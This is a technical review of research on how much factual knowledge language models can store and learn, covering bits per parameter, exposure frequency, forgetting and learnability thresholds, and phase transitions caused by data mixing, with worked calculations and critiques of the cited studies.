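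In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The 32-expert models used about 9% of their parameters on each token but still stored three-quarters as much factual knowledge per parameter as ordinary models. The total parameter count is therefore a much better predictor of how many facts such a model can store than the number of parameters used per token.

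Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits after training, matters for anyone running a small model on a phone. Allen-Zhu and Li found no measurable loss of capacity when going from 16 bits to 8, but going to 4 bits reduced capacity by more than half. The memory saved doesn't make up for this loss. A 4-bit model could fit twice as many parameters as an 8-bit model in the same space, but at 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, it would hold only 1.4 bits for every 2 in the 8-bit model. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantization method, however, and suggest that training with low precision from the start might do better.

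The junk data consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million people, so large that a typical person never appeared twice. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training text, the models stored about a twentieth as much from the useful biographies, even though each person in those still had 100 exposures. The junk slowed learning rather than filling up the parameters, since the models learned almost nothing about the people in it, and most of the loss disappeared when the useful biographies had 1,000 exposures. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Starting every useful biography with a special marker reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and a web address at the top of a Wikipedia page might serve the same purpose in real training data.

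### Why random text gives a higher figure

Later work has confirmed that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, rather than 2, in *How much do language models memorize?*

The researchers used text with no structure. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how many bits the trained model saved on each sequence by subtracting the sequence's total loss in bits from 704. They kept adding sequences until the total saved stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. The models ranged from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so most were smaller than any language model people use.

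Precision again mattered little. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues count every token of a string that the model only has to reproduce, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, leaving out the capacity the model uses for grammar, templates and recognizing the same fact in different words. A rough calculation suggests that this could account for much of the gap between the two figures. In the version with one fixed biography per person, the choice and order of sentences in each biography add $\log_2(50^6 \times 6!)$, or about 43 bits, almost as much as the facts. If a model memorized this too, its total would be between 3 and 4 bits per parameter.

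The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, which repeated each sequence more than 100,000 times in a set of 16,000, but only about 500 times in a set of 4 million and 250 times in a set of 8 million. One of their models fell roughly a fifth short of its usual capacity on the set of 4 million and nearly a half short on the set of 8 million. They expected longer training to close the gap. Both teams' figures are in principle lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible parameters.

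For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate what they call unintended memorization from generalization by subtracting whatever a reference model trained on much more text could also predict. A well-known fact such as Curie's birthplace would then hardly count, since the reference model could predict it too. This makes sense for studying whether models leak their training data, but it means that dividing 3.6 bits by the size of a fact doesn't give the number of facts a model knows.

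A third estimate shows how much the constant depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to very small Transformers that learn random labels, and finds that the amount they store grows nearly linearly with parameter count, at only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### Real facts cost more

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real records instead of invented people. Their table listed details of 10 million Chinese companies, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude, and they trained models to complete one detail at a time. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model gets at least 95% exactly right, so partly learned facts do not count.

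Capacity rose linearly with model size from 30 million to 500 million parameters. A line fitted only to the smaller models correctly predicted the capacity of the largest, which had eight times as many parameters outside its token table. Repetition mattered as much as with the invented biographies. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models could hardly reach the 95% standard for any number of facts, and capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

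The number of facts a model could memorize from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, also grew linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues extended this line to all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion entries and estimated that memorizing them would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The exact number is unreliable because the extrapolation covers a more than thousandfold increase in model size. Still, it implies about 67 parameters per fact, which is high. Picking one person out of a million takes only 20 bits, which should need 20 parameters at 1 bit per parameter.

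The strict 95% standard probably explains part of the difference, and inefficient storage of related facts may explain another part. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on both "who represents this company?" and "which company does this person represent?", it did no better than with two unrelated sets of facts. It also did no better when one fact could be calculated from two others by subtraction, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. Only closely matched details of the same company, like its type and the code for that type, seemed to share storage. Training the model to classify sentences at the same time also reduced the number of facts it memorized, so a general-purpose model has less room for facts than one trained only on facts.

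Some facts take fewer than $\log_2 K$ bits to store, though. A company's name may contain its region, which narrows down the longitude, and its type of business helps predict its registered capital, since a fruit shop rarely has as much as an investment firm.

### Do released models follow the law?

Nobody can count the facts in the training text of a typical released model, so testing the law there takes an indirect approach. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, and compared their scores with their parameter counts. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

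The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, which Li sorted with a ladder of six models. Tier 1 has questions that Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters could answer, such as the capital of Norway. Tier 2 has those that it missed and the 7-billion version got right, and so on up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7. The first version of the study, from April 2026, covered 89 open models. The revised version covers 93, with this fit for a model of $N$ billion parameters:

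$$\text{score} = 24.2\% + 15.9\% \times \log_{10} N$$

The fit predicts a score of about 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 40% for one with 10 billion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

An independent re-analysis of the first version found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers or towns shared a name. The original scoring also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, then raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Correcting both problems lowered the share of variation explained by the fit from 92% to about 82% and reduced the estimated sizes of the largest commercial models several-fold. Li acknowledged the criticism, removed 89 questions and dropped the penalty.

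The penalty has a large effect on small models because many of them guess. Gemma 3 1B scores 20% under the revised scoring. With the penalty, the same answers would score about 9% if negative tiers count as zero and about −57% if they don't. The 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, which answers fewer questions correctly but declines more often, would score about −22%. A score with a penalty reflects both a model's factual knowledge and how often it guesses, so it is a poor basis for estimating storage.

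Even in the revised version, the formula makes scores rise with the logarithm of size, while the storage experiments found that capacity rises in direct proportion to it. The two findings needn't conflict, since each new tier may stand for a far larger pool of obscure facts. But the slope follows largely from how Li built the test. The five open models on the ladder run from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and each step up adds one tier, or 14 points. That alone would produce about 17 points for every tenfold increase in size. The informative evidence is how closely models that weren't on the ladder follow the same line.

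Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters follow the formula loosely. A line fitted to the 25 models of that size in Li's results rises about 17 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores. But nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters score from 34% to 46%, a spread that, under the formula, would correspond to a more than fivefold difference in size. Scores on individual tiers are clearer, as these two groups of models from Hugging Face and Meta show.

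| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 48% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 82% | 54% | 13% | 18% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 95% | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 88% | 31% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 96% | 51% | 1% |

In the first three tiers, every larger model does better than the smaller ones in its group. Tier 7 looks like noise at these sizes. SmolLM2 360M is very unlikely to know six times as many obscure facts as the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Its score more likely comes from lucky guesses, especially since the judge gave half credit for naming a researcher's field without any evidence. Because of those points, the formula estimates the model's size at about 2 billion parameters, five times its real size.

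Another of Li's findings held up in the re-analysis. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score noticeably higher than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero, while scores on reasoning tests rose quickly. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8% and the much newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 44.1%. A limit on how many facts a model of a given size can store could explain this result. It could also occur if developers had added mostly mathematics and code to the training data, which would give obscure facts few extra exposures.

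So the test supports the conclusion that, among small models, more parameters usually mean more recalled facts. It can't confirm a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, or any other constant, because it measures only the facts a model can recall, not all the facts it stores. Calderon and colleagues found that their smallest Gemma model could recall only 6% of the facts it had encoded.

### Which facts are kept

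A model's capacity limits how many facts it can store, but which facts it stores also depends on how often it sees them and in what order. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates recall to both model size and topic frequency. With mixed training data, storage can also jump suddenly at a certain model size instead of growing steadily. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order. A model trained only on book authors memorized 76% of them. When they trained it on book authors first and then on company longitudes, it could no longer name any of the authors, though it had memorized only 18% of the longitudes. Ordinary pretraining mixes topics more evenly, so the effect should be milder there, but a rare fact that appears only early in training could be lost in the same way.

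A model that stores one fact about a subject may not store others. For institutions and places with articles in at least 16 languages of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47% of the time. Most writers who mention a famous bridge have no reason to give the year it opened.

A model with greater capacity may still answer when it lacks a fact. On tier 5, Gemma 3 1B answered about 1% of the questions correctly and 97% incorrectly. The 27-billion-parameter version got 15% right and 85% wrong, so it knew more of the answers but still almost never declined.

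## Training data: how often a fact appears, and how much else there is to learn

A model with enough capacity to store a fact may still not learn it. Each exposure to the fact slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it, but training on other text then reverses part of that increase. Whether a small model can recall a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears and how much other text comes between appearances.

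### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process one training step at a time. They resumed pretraining on partly trained copies of Ai2's 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, with 120 invented passages added to the data. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister named Zorgon. The models could have learned the invented facts only from these passages.

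A third of the passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different wordings, and the rest appeared once. After each step, the researchers measured the log probability of each test sentence's last few words, such as "Zorgon's leadership". Some test sentences copied a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its sentences.

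Log probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then declined. The first exposure gave the largest jump, and later jumps were smaller and roughly equal in size. So the models learned a fact by accumulating small gains, losing part of each before the next exposure.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. Copies of the larger model that had already processed about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount from a new passage, even with the same learning rate (the setting that controls how large each adjustment is). So a longer training run seems to help mainly because it contains more exposures, rather than because the model gets better at learning facts. But the earliest copy of the 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically, so small models may need a certain amount of text before they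 learn facts steadily.

### How later training erodes the gain

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues tracked the share $R$ of the total gain that was left $t$ steps after the last peak. It fell by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in $t$:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

This makes the probability itself fall as a power of the number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with passages in varied wording and paraphrased test sentences, $a$ was 0.23. The researchers estimated that the gain would be gone after about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps. Together, the two figures give

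$$R(t) \approx 0.99 - 0.23\,\log_{10} t$$

For example, if an answer's probability rose from 1% before the exposures to 7.4% at the peak (a gain of 2 in natural log probability), it would fall to 2.9% after 100 steps, 1.8% after 1,000 and 1.2% after 10,000.

In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, the gain would disappear after about 22 billion tokens. If a fact appears less often than that, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and can't learn the fact, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold.

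Gains can also level off for facts that appear more often. If gains from separate exposures add up, the formula for the larger model implies that a fact seen every 1,000 steps would eventually retain about 1.8 times the gain from one fresh exposure, measured just before each new exposure. A fact seen every 5,000 steps would retain only a quarter of the gain from one fresh exposure.

These thresholds are rough because the researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the last passage and extended the fitted line from there. Across different kinds of passages and test sentences, their estimates at this stage range from 13 billion to 52 billion tokens for the smaller model and from 87 billion to 760 billion for the larger. These ranges don't overlap, so the larger model's advantage is clearer than the exact value of either threshold. The study measured only probabilities,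 so it doesn't show when a model would start giving the right answer.

Identical repetition raised the probability more than varied wording did at first, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended at similar levels. This is one reason to remove duplicate documents from training data.

Batch size, the amount of text in each training step, also affects how long the gain lasts. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated lifetime of the gain fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. Most of this 35-fold drop came from each step covering a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the lifetime fell by only about half. Each exposure also gave a larger gain, because the passage made up more of its batch.

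Small research models are often trained with small batches. The Classical Chinese model's training steps had the same number of tokens as the reduced batches here. A fact mentioned once in its corpus recurred about every 1.56 billion tokens during training. That interval is not far below the threshold estimated for a model about twenty times larger, so the small model may have forgotten many such facts between passes.

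### Exposures needed in a real corpus

Researchers can easily control how often a model sees an invented passage, but real facts appear at irregular intervals and in many forms. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often real facts appear in about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on this text and tested them with BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts such as capitals and manufacturers. Each option is used to complete a statement, and the model's answer is the option whose statement it assigns the highest probability.

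The researchers described the chance of a correct answer after $x$ exposures with the formula

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Fitting it to all the models gave $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, so a model has a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no counted exposures. The exponent $\alpha$ differs between models, and a higher value means faster learning. Solving for $x$ gives the exposures needed for a chosen accuracy $A$:

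$$x = \left(\frac{0.88}{1-A}\right)^{1/\alpha} - 1$$

The table applies this to the four Transformers in the study.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Exposures for 30% accuracy | For 40% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 209 million parameters | 0.084 | 14 | 95 | 840 |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million | 0.098 | 9 | 49 | 320 |
| Llama design, 208 million | 0.103 | 8 | 40 | 240 |
| Llama design, 360 million | 0.120 | 6 | 23 | 110 |

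Within each design, a model with about 1.7 times as many parameters needs fewer than half as many exposures to reach 50%. The smaller Llama model also needs fewer than the larger GPT-2 model, so size isn't the only factor. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 did better than Llama at 100 exposures, and attributed this to the type of feed-forward layer. The comparison here doesn't isolate the effect of that layer, because the small Llama model had 36 layers and the small GPT-2 model had 24.

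The formula fits common facts badly. For the smaller Llama model, it predicts 57% accuracy at 1,024 exposures and 73% at 100,000, but the model correctly answered 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 exposures. The table is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting any one model's accuracy.

The benefit of size was also limited to less common facts. On facts with fewer than 1,024 exposures, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.7% as the Llama models got larger. On more common facts, it fell from 88.7% to 85.4%, but this drop may be noise because the overall scores imply that only about 3% of the facts were that common.

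Christoph and colleagues also tested each model 42 times during training. Accuracy at a given number of exposures mostly settled fairly early, which fits the finding that OLMo's gain per exposure did not improve with further training.

The exposure counts are approximate. The researchers counted a sentence if it named both parts of the fact, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing", even if it didn't state the connection. They missed sentences that use a pronoun for one part, which may be common. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a 3.6-billion-token corpus with 400 million labelled mentions of people, places and other entities. Software that links words like "she" or "the company" to a name found 310 million of these, some of which other methods also found.

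### Frequency is not enough

Paris and Europe appear together in a huge number of documents, but a model given "Paris is located in" will usually continue with "France". *Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fact is easier to learn when its subject and answer seldom appear apart. It combines this property, which it calls specificity, with frequency and model size in a single score.

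Let $P(s)$ be the share of documents that contain the subject, $P(o)$ the share that contain the answer, and $P(s,o)$ the share that contain both. The calculation starts with

$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

If two names appear together in 10% of documents and nowhere else, $I$ is 0.33. If they still appear together in 10% but the subject appears in 20% overall and the answer in 40%, $I$ drops to 0.03. The researchers take the logarithm of $I$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score called MI. Size-dependent Mutual Information, or SMI, then adds the parameter count $\Phi$:

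$$\text{SMI} = \text{MI}^{\,1 + 1/\log_2 \Phi}$$

Jiang and colleagues searched for 12,671 facts in the training corpora of 24 models, which range from 14 million to 176 billion parameters. They asked about each fact in 20 wordings and sampled 20 answers to each. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy each score explains ($R^2$) for four models from the Pythia family. The last two columns cover only the fifth of facts whose subject and answer appear together least often.

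| Pythia model | Joint count only | MI | SMI | Rarest fifth, joint count only | Rarest fifth, SMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 410 million | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Specificity adds a lot, especially for rare facts. Some individual cases are striking. The Hungarian football club Csepel SC appears in only 398 documents, but 172 of them also mention Budapest, and a 13-billion-parameter model placed the club's headquarters there 66% of the time. The same model answered "Europe" for Paris only 4% of the time, despite 3.8 million joint appearances. (The second result partly reflects the scoring, since "France" is a correct answer too.)

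Model size barely changes SMI. With an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for a 14-million-parameter model and 0.490 for a 12-billion-parameter one, though the larger model is far more accurate. The $R^2$ values don't reflect this because each comes from a line fitted to a single model, so size doesn't vary. SMI can therefore help predict which facts a given model will recall, but not how many more a larger model would recall.

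The $R^2$ values also describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For individual facts, predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter model are typically off by 27 percentage points, compared with 29 for predictions based on the joint count alone.

The results for very small models have another problem. The four smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 160 million parameters, each scored at least 80% on exactly 598 facts and did poorly on nearly all the others. This suggests that models can guess those 598 answers from the wording of the questions, perhaps because the answer is part of the subject's name.

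Jiang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of an upper limit on what pretraining alone can achieve, because even facts with the highest SMI reached only about 53% to 63% accuracy in four of the larger models. But a model had to answer all 20 wordings of a question correctly to get a perfect score, and some wordings are odd, such as "[name]'s nativity is". The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on birthplaces ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the wording. Much of the apparent limit may therefore come from how the questions were worded.

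### A joint law of model size and topic frequency

*Predictable Confabulations* combines model size and frequency in one formula and fits it to many models at once. The researchers asked 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (dense models use all their parameters on every token) to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

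A verification tool scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with scholarly databases. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. One of them co-founded the company behind the tool, so the others had human reviewers check 288 references. The tool's ratings matched 94.4% of the human ratings, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

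For a model with $P$ billion parameters and a topic with $S$ works in OpenAlex, the fitted law is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $S$ = 100,000, the frequency term is 0.46 × 5 = 2.30. The size term is 0 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.34 for 8 billion and 2.73 for 70 billion. The totals are −2.89, −1.55 and −0.16, which give the middle column of this table.

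| Parameters | $S$ = 1,000 | $S$ = 100,000 | $S$ = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 inside the brackets, while a tenfold increase in topic frequency adds 0.46. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore has the same effect as increasing topic frequency by 1.48/0.46, or about 3.2, orders of magnitude, which is roughly 1,600-fold. Having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the parameter count.

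For small models, the law predicts poor results on every topic. An 8-billion-parameter model would need a topic with about 240 million works to reach a quality of 0.5, nearly 30 times as many as the largest topic in the study has. Rare topics are hard even for very large models. The formula puts the size needed for a quality of 0.9 on the 32-work topic at about 33 trillion parameters. (The paper says about 50 trillion, which its published coefficients don't quite reproduce.)

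The formula is based on the idea that a model with more facts than dimensions has to store them in overlapping directions, so recalling one fact also picks up interference from others. Seeing a fact more often strengthens its signal, and a larger network reduces the overlap. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve because it is consistent with this idea, but they did not derive it, and other curves might fit as well.

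At the bottom of the curve, which the paper calls the floor, models repeat templates instead of recalling references. The tool could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. On political science, the model listed Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* eight times out of nine, changing only the year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

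Models in the middle range often recall a real work but get some details wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, 30% of the references were fully verified and 42% could not be verified at all. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63% and 18%. Quality levels off toward the top, where the best closed models scored about 0.8.

The law explains 60% of the variation in quality, 42% through model size alone and 18% through topic frequency. The unexplained 40% matters a great deal for small models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but their average qualities are 0.32 and 0.05. Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.11, far below the smaller Llama model. Only four of the 16 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the curve depends mostly on larger ones.

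The number of works on a topic is also a proxy for exposures. New papers on malaria repeat some known references and add new ones, so ten times as many papers don't mean ten times as many exposures of each reference. This may explain why model size has such a large effect in the law. The law implies that a model with 1.7 times as many parameters could reach the same quality on a topic with less than a fifth as many works, whereas the Wikipedia models needed a little under half as many exposures for the same increase in size.

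The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled correctly had a median of 806. This result doesn't depend on topic counts, and it suggests that larger models recall less frequently mentioned works, as the law predicts. But the whole study is correlational, since it didn't vary the frequencies experimentally, and it covers only scholarly references in English, requested with a single prompt. Other facts, such as founding dates or birthplaces, might follow a curve with different coefficients.

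### What a larger corpus does at fixed model size

A larger corpus can repeat old facts, add new ones, or both. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues examined the case where all the added text is new. They trained Transformers with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters (not counting the token table) on statements from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. Each statement appeared once per pass through the data, so a larger dataset gave the model more to learn without repeating any statement more often.

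The researchers then gave the models a subject and a relation, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair. Models of the same size, trained for the same number of passes over the data, hallucinated more when the dataset had 65 million statements than when it had 6.5 million. On the same dataset, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less.

The models needed at least 20 passes over the training data to get close to their lowest hallucination rates. Even then, the largest model gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on the smaller dataset. It had about 250 parameters per statement, so lack of space was probably not the reason. On the larger dataset it had only 25, much closer to the storage limits described earlier. Part of the error came from random sampling, since always choosing the most probable token reduced the error rate to about 1.5%.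 However, this also made the models list fewer of the correct answers when there were several, such as the tracks on an album.

On facts held out of the training data, every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time, and the rate eventually rose with more passes over the training data. Some of these facts can be inferred from others, and the models apparently got worse at inferring them as they memorized. Reducing the hallucination rate on the training facts to 5% also required models about ten times larger than the Chinchilla guideline would suggest for that amount of data.

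Hron and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the hallucinations and concluded that hallucinations from larger, longer-trained models are harder to detect. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they treated their score, AUC-PR, as independent of how common hallucinations are. AUC-PR measures how well a detector finds hallucinations without flagging correct answers. A detector that guesses at random would score about 0.50 on a model that hallucinates half the time, but about 0.05 on one that hallucinates 5% of the time. Scores would therefore tend to fall as models improved, even if individual errors were no harder to detect.

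Ordinary text, by contrast, repeats many facts. If a corpus grows tenfold and its composition stays the same, each recurring fact gets ten times as many exposures at the same average interval. For the larger Llama model in the Wikipedia study, the formula implies that going from 10 exposures to 100 raises accuracy from 34% to 49%. This estimate is probably too high for a larger corpus, because the same parameters would also have to store more facts.

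The topic of the added text can matter more than the amount. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) trained five models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters on the same 131 billion tokens of mostly Romanian web text. The largest answered 69.9% of quiz questions about Romania correctly, compared with 53.1% for RoLlama2-7B, a slightly larger model that other researchers had adapted from Meta's Llama 2. Rotaru notes that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in more than their data.

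The Neurograf training data included ten copies of Romanian Wikipedia. This raised Wikipedia's share of the text only from 0.03% to 0.30%, but a fact found nowhere else in the data would appear ten times instead of once.

A much larger model shows the same dependence on content. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that Yandex trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, with about 3 billion parameters active per token. On HardMultiQA, Yandex's main test of Russian factual knowledge for larger models, it scored 67.9%, slightly more than the 65.9% scored by the company's earlier 235-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, an English test, it scored 79.0% and the earlier model scored 84.0%. Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super did better than both in English (89.8%) but much worse in Russian (54.5%).

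None of these experiments isolates the effect of going from billions to trillions of tokens in a small model. The closest evidence is Li's finding that newer open models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, even though developers now train small models on far more text. The learnability threshold may be one reason. A 1-billion-parameter model might need to see a fact every 22 billion tokens or so to learn it, which is about 230 times in a 5-trillion-token run. Adding more text with the same composition would lengthen the run without bringing the exposures closer together.

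## When facts appear: thresholds in model size, data share and training time

Chang and colleagues extrapolated their learnability threshold. A more direct way to look for thresholds is to train many small models on mixtures of facts and ordinary text, then check which ones can recall the facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

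### Model size and data share

The facts came from invented biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. Each biography gave five details about a person and was worded differently each time it appeared. The rest of the training text came from a large collection of educational web pages. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. To test recall, the researchers gave each model an opening such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only an exact match as correct.

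In the first experiment, researchers trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of text, including biographies of 320,000 people. The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Above a certain size, accuracy rose steeply to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text.

Changing the mixing ratio at a fixed model size had a similar effect. The table shows accuracy averaged over three training runs of a 70-million-parameter model. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

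| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A higher ratio also means more exposures, so Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a ratio of 20%. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing. In the shorter run at 45%, each biography had appeared only about 450 times.

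Lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure either. The 320,000 biographies contain about 18 million bits, including names. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits.

The model might still learn the biographies with more training, but at low ratios this would take too long to be practical. As the ratio fell from 80% to 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to one over the ratio, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

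### Why a model can skip a whole dataset

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by how training allocates a model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so the model does best by using each bit of capacity where it lowers that loss most. For web text, each additional bit helps less than the one before, because the first bits capture common words and grammar, which help predict nearly every sentence, while later bits capture rarer patterns. For equally frequent facts, each additional bit helps the same amount, because the thousandth birthplace is as useful for prediction as the first.

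Let $M$ be the capacity in bits, $r$ the mixing ratio and $p$ the frequency of each fact within the biographies. One more bit of facts lowers the average loss by $rp$. If the loss on web text falls as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, one more bit of web knowledge lowers the average loss by $(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Storing facts becomes worthwhile when

$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A made-up example shows how the best allocation switches. Suppose capacity is measured in millions of bits, with $A = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The next million bits of web knowledge then lower the web loss by about $M^{-1.5}$. Suppose also that the biographies contain 10 million bits of facts, and that each million bits stored lowers the biography loss by 1/16.

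At a mixing ratio of 20%, storing a million bits of facts lowers the average loss by 0.2 × 1/16, or 0.0125. Storing another million bits of web knowledge lowers it by 0.8 × $M^{-1.5}$, where $M$ is the capacity already used for web text, in millions of bits. That is 0.1 when $M$ is 4 but only 0.0125 when $M$ is 16. A model with a capacity of 16 million bits or less should therefore store only web text. In a larger model, the next 10 million bits should go to facts and the rest to web text. At a ratio of 10%, a million bits of facts lowers the loss by half as much, and the threshold rises to 27.5 million bits.

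| Capacity (million bits) | Facts stored at a 20% ratio | Facts stored at a 10% ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 50% | 0% |
| 26 | 100% | 0% |
| 32.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 37.5 | 100% | 100% |

A model with a capacity of 26 million bits has room for all the facts at both ratios, but it stores every fact at one ratio and none at the other. Without competing text, even the smallest model would start storing facts immediately, which is why capacity grew linearly in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

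In this example, recall stays at zero and then climbs steadily over a range of capacity equal to the number of bits needed to store the facts. In Gu and colleagues' first experiment, that range would be about 18 million bits, or 9 million parameters at 2 bits each. Neighbouring Pythia models differ by much more than that (70 million and 160 million parameters, for example), so the whole climb could fall between two of them and look like a jump.

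The account also predicts that discarding some facts can raise accuracy, because the remaining ones then appear more often. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million people at a 20% ratio scored no better than guessing. When the researchers kept only 720,000 of the people at the same ratio, accuracy rose to 39.8%. With 800,000 people, each fact appeared only 10% less often than with 720,000, but accuracy was 1.2%.

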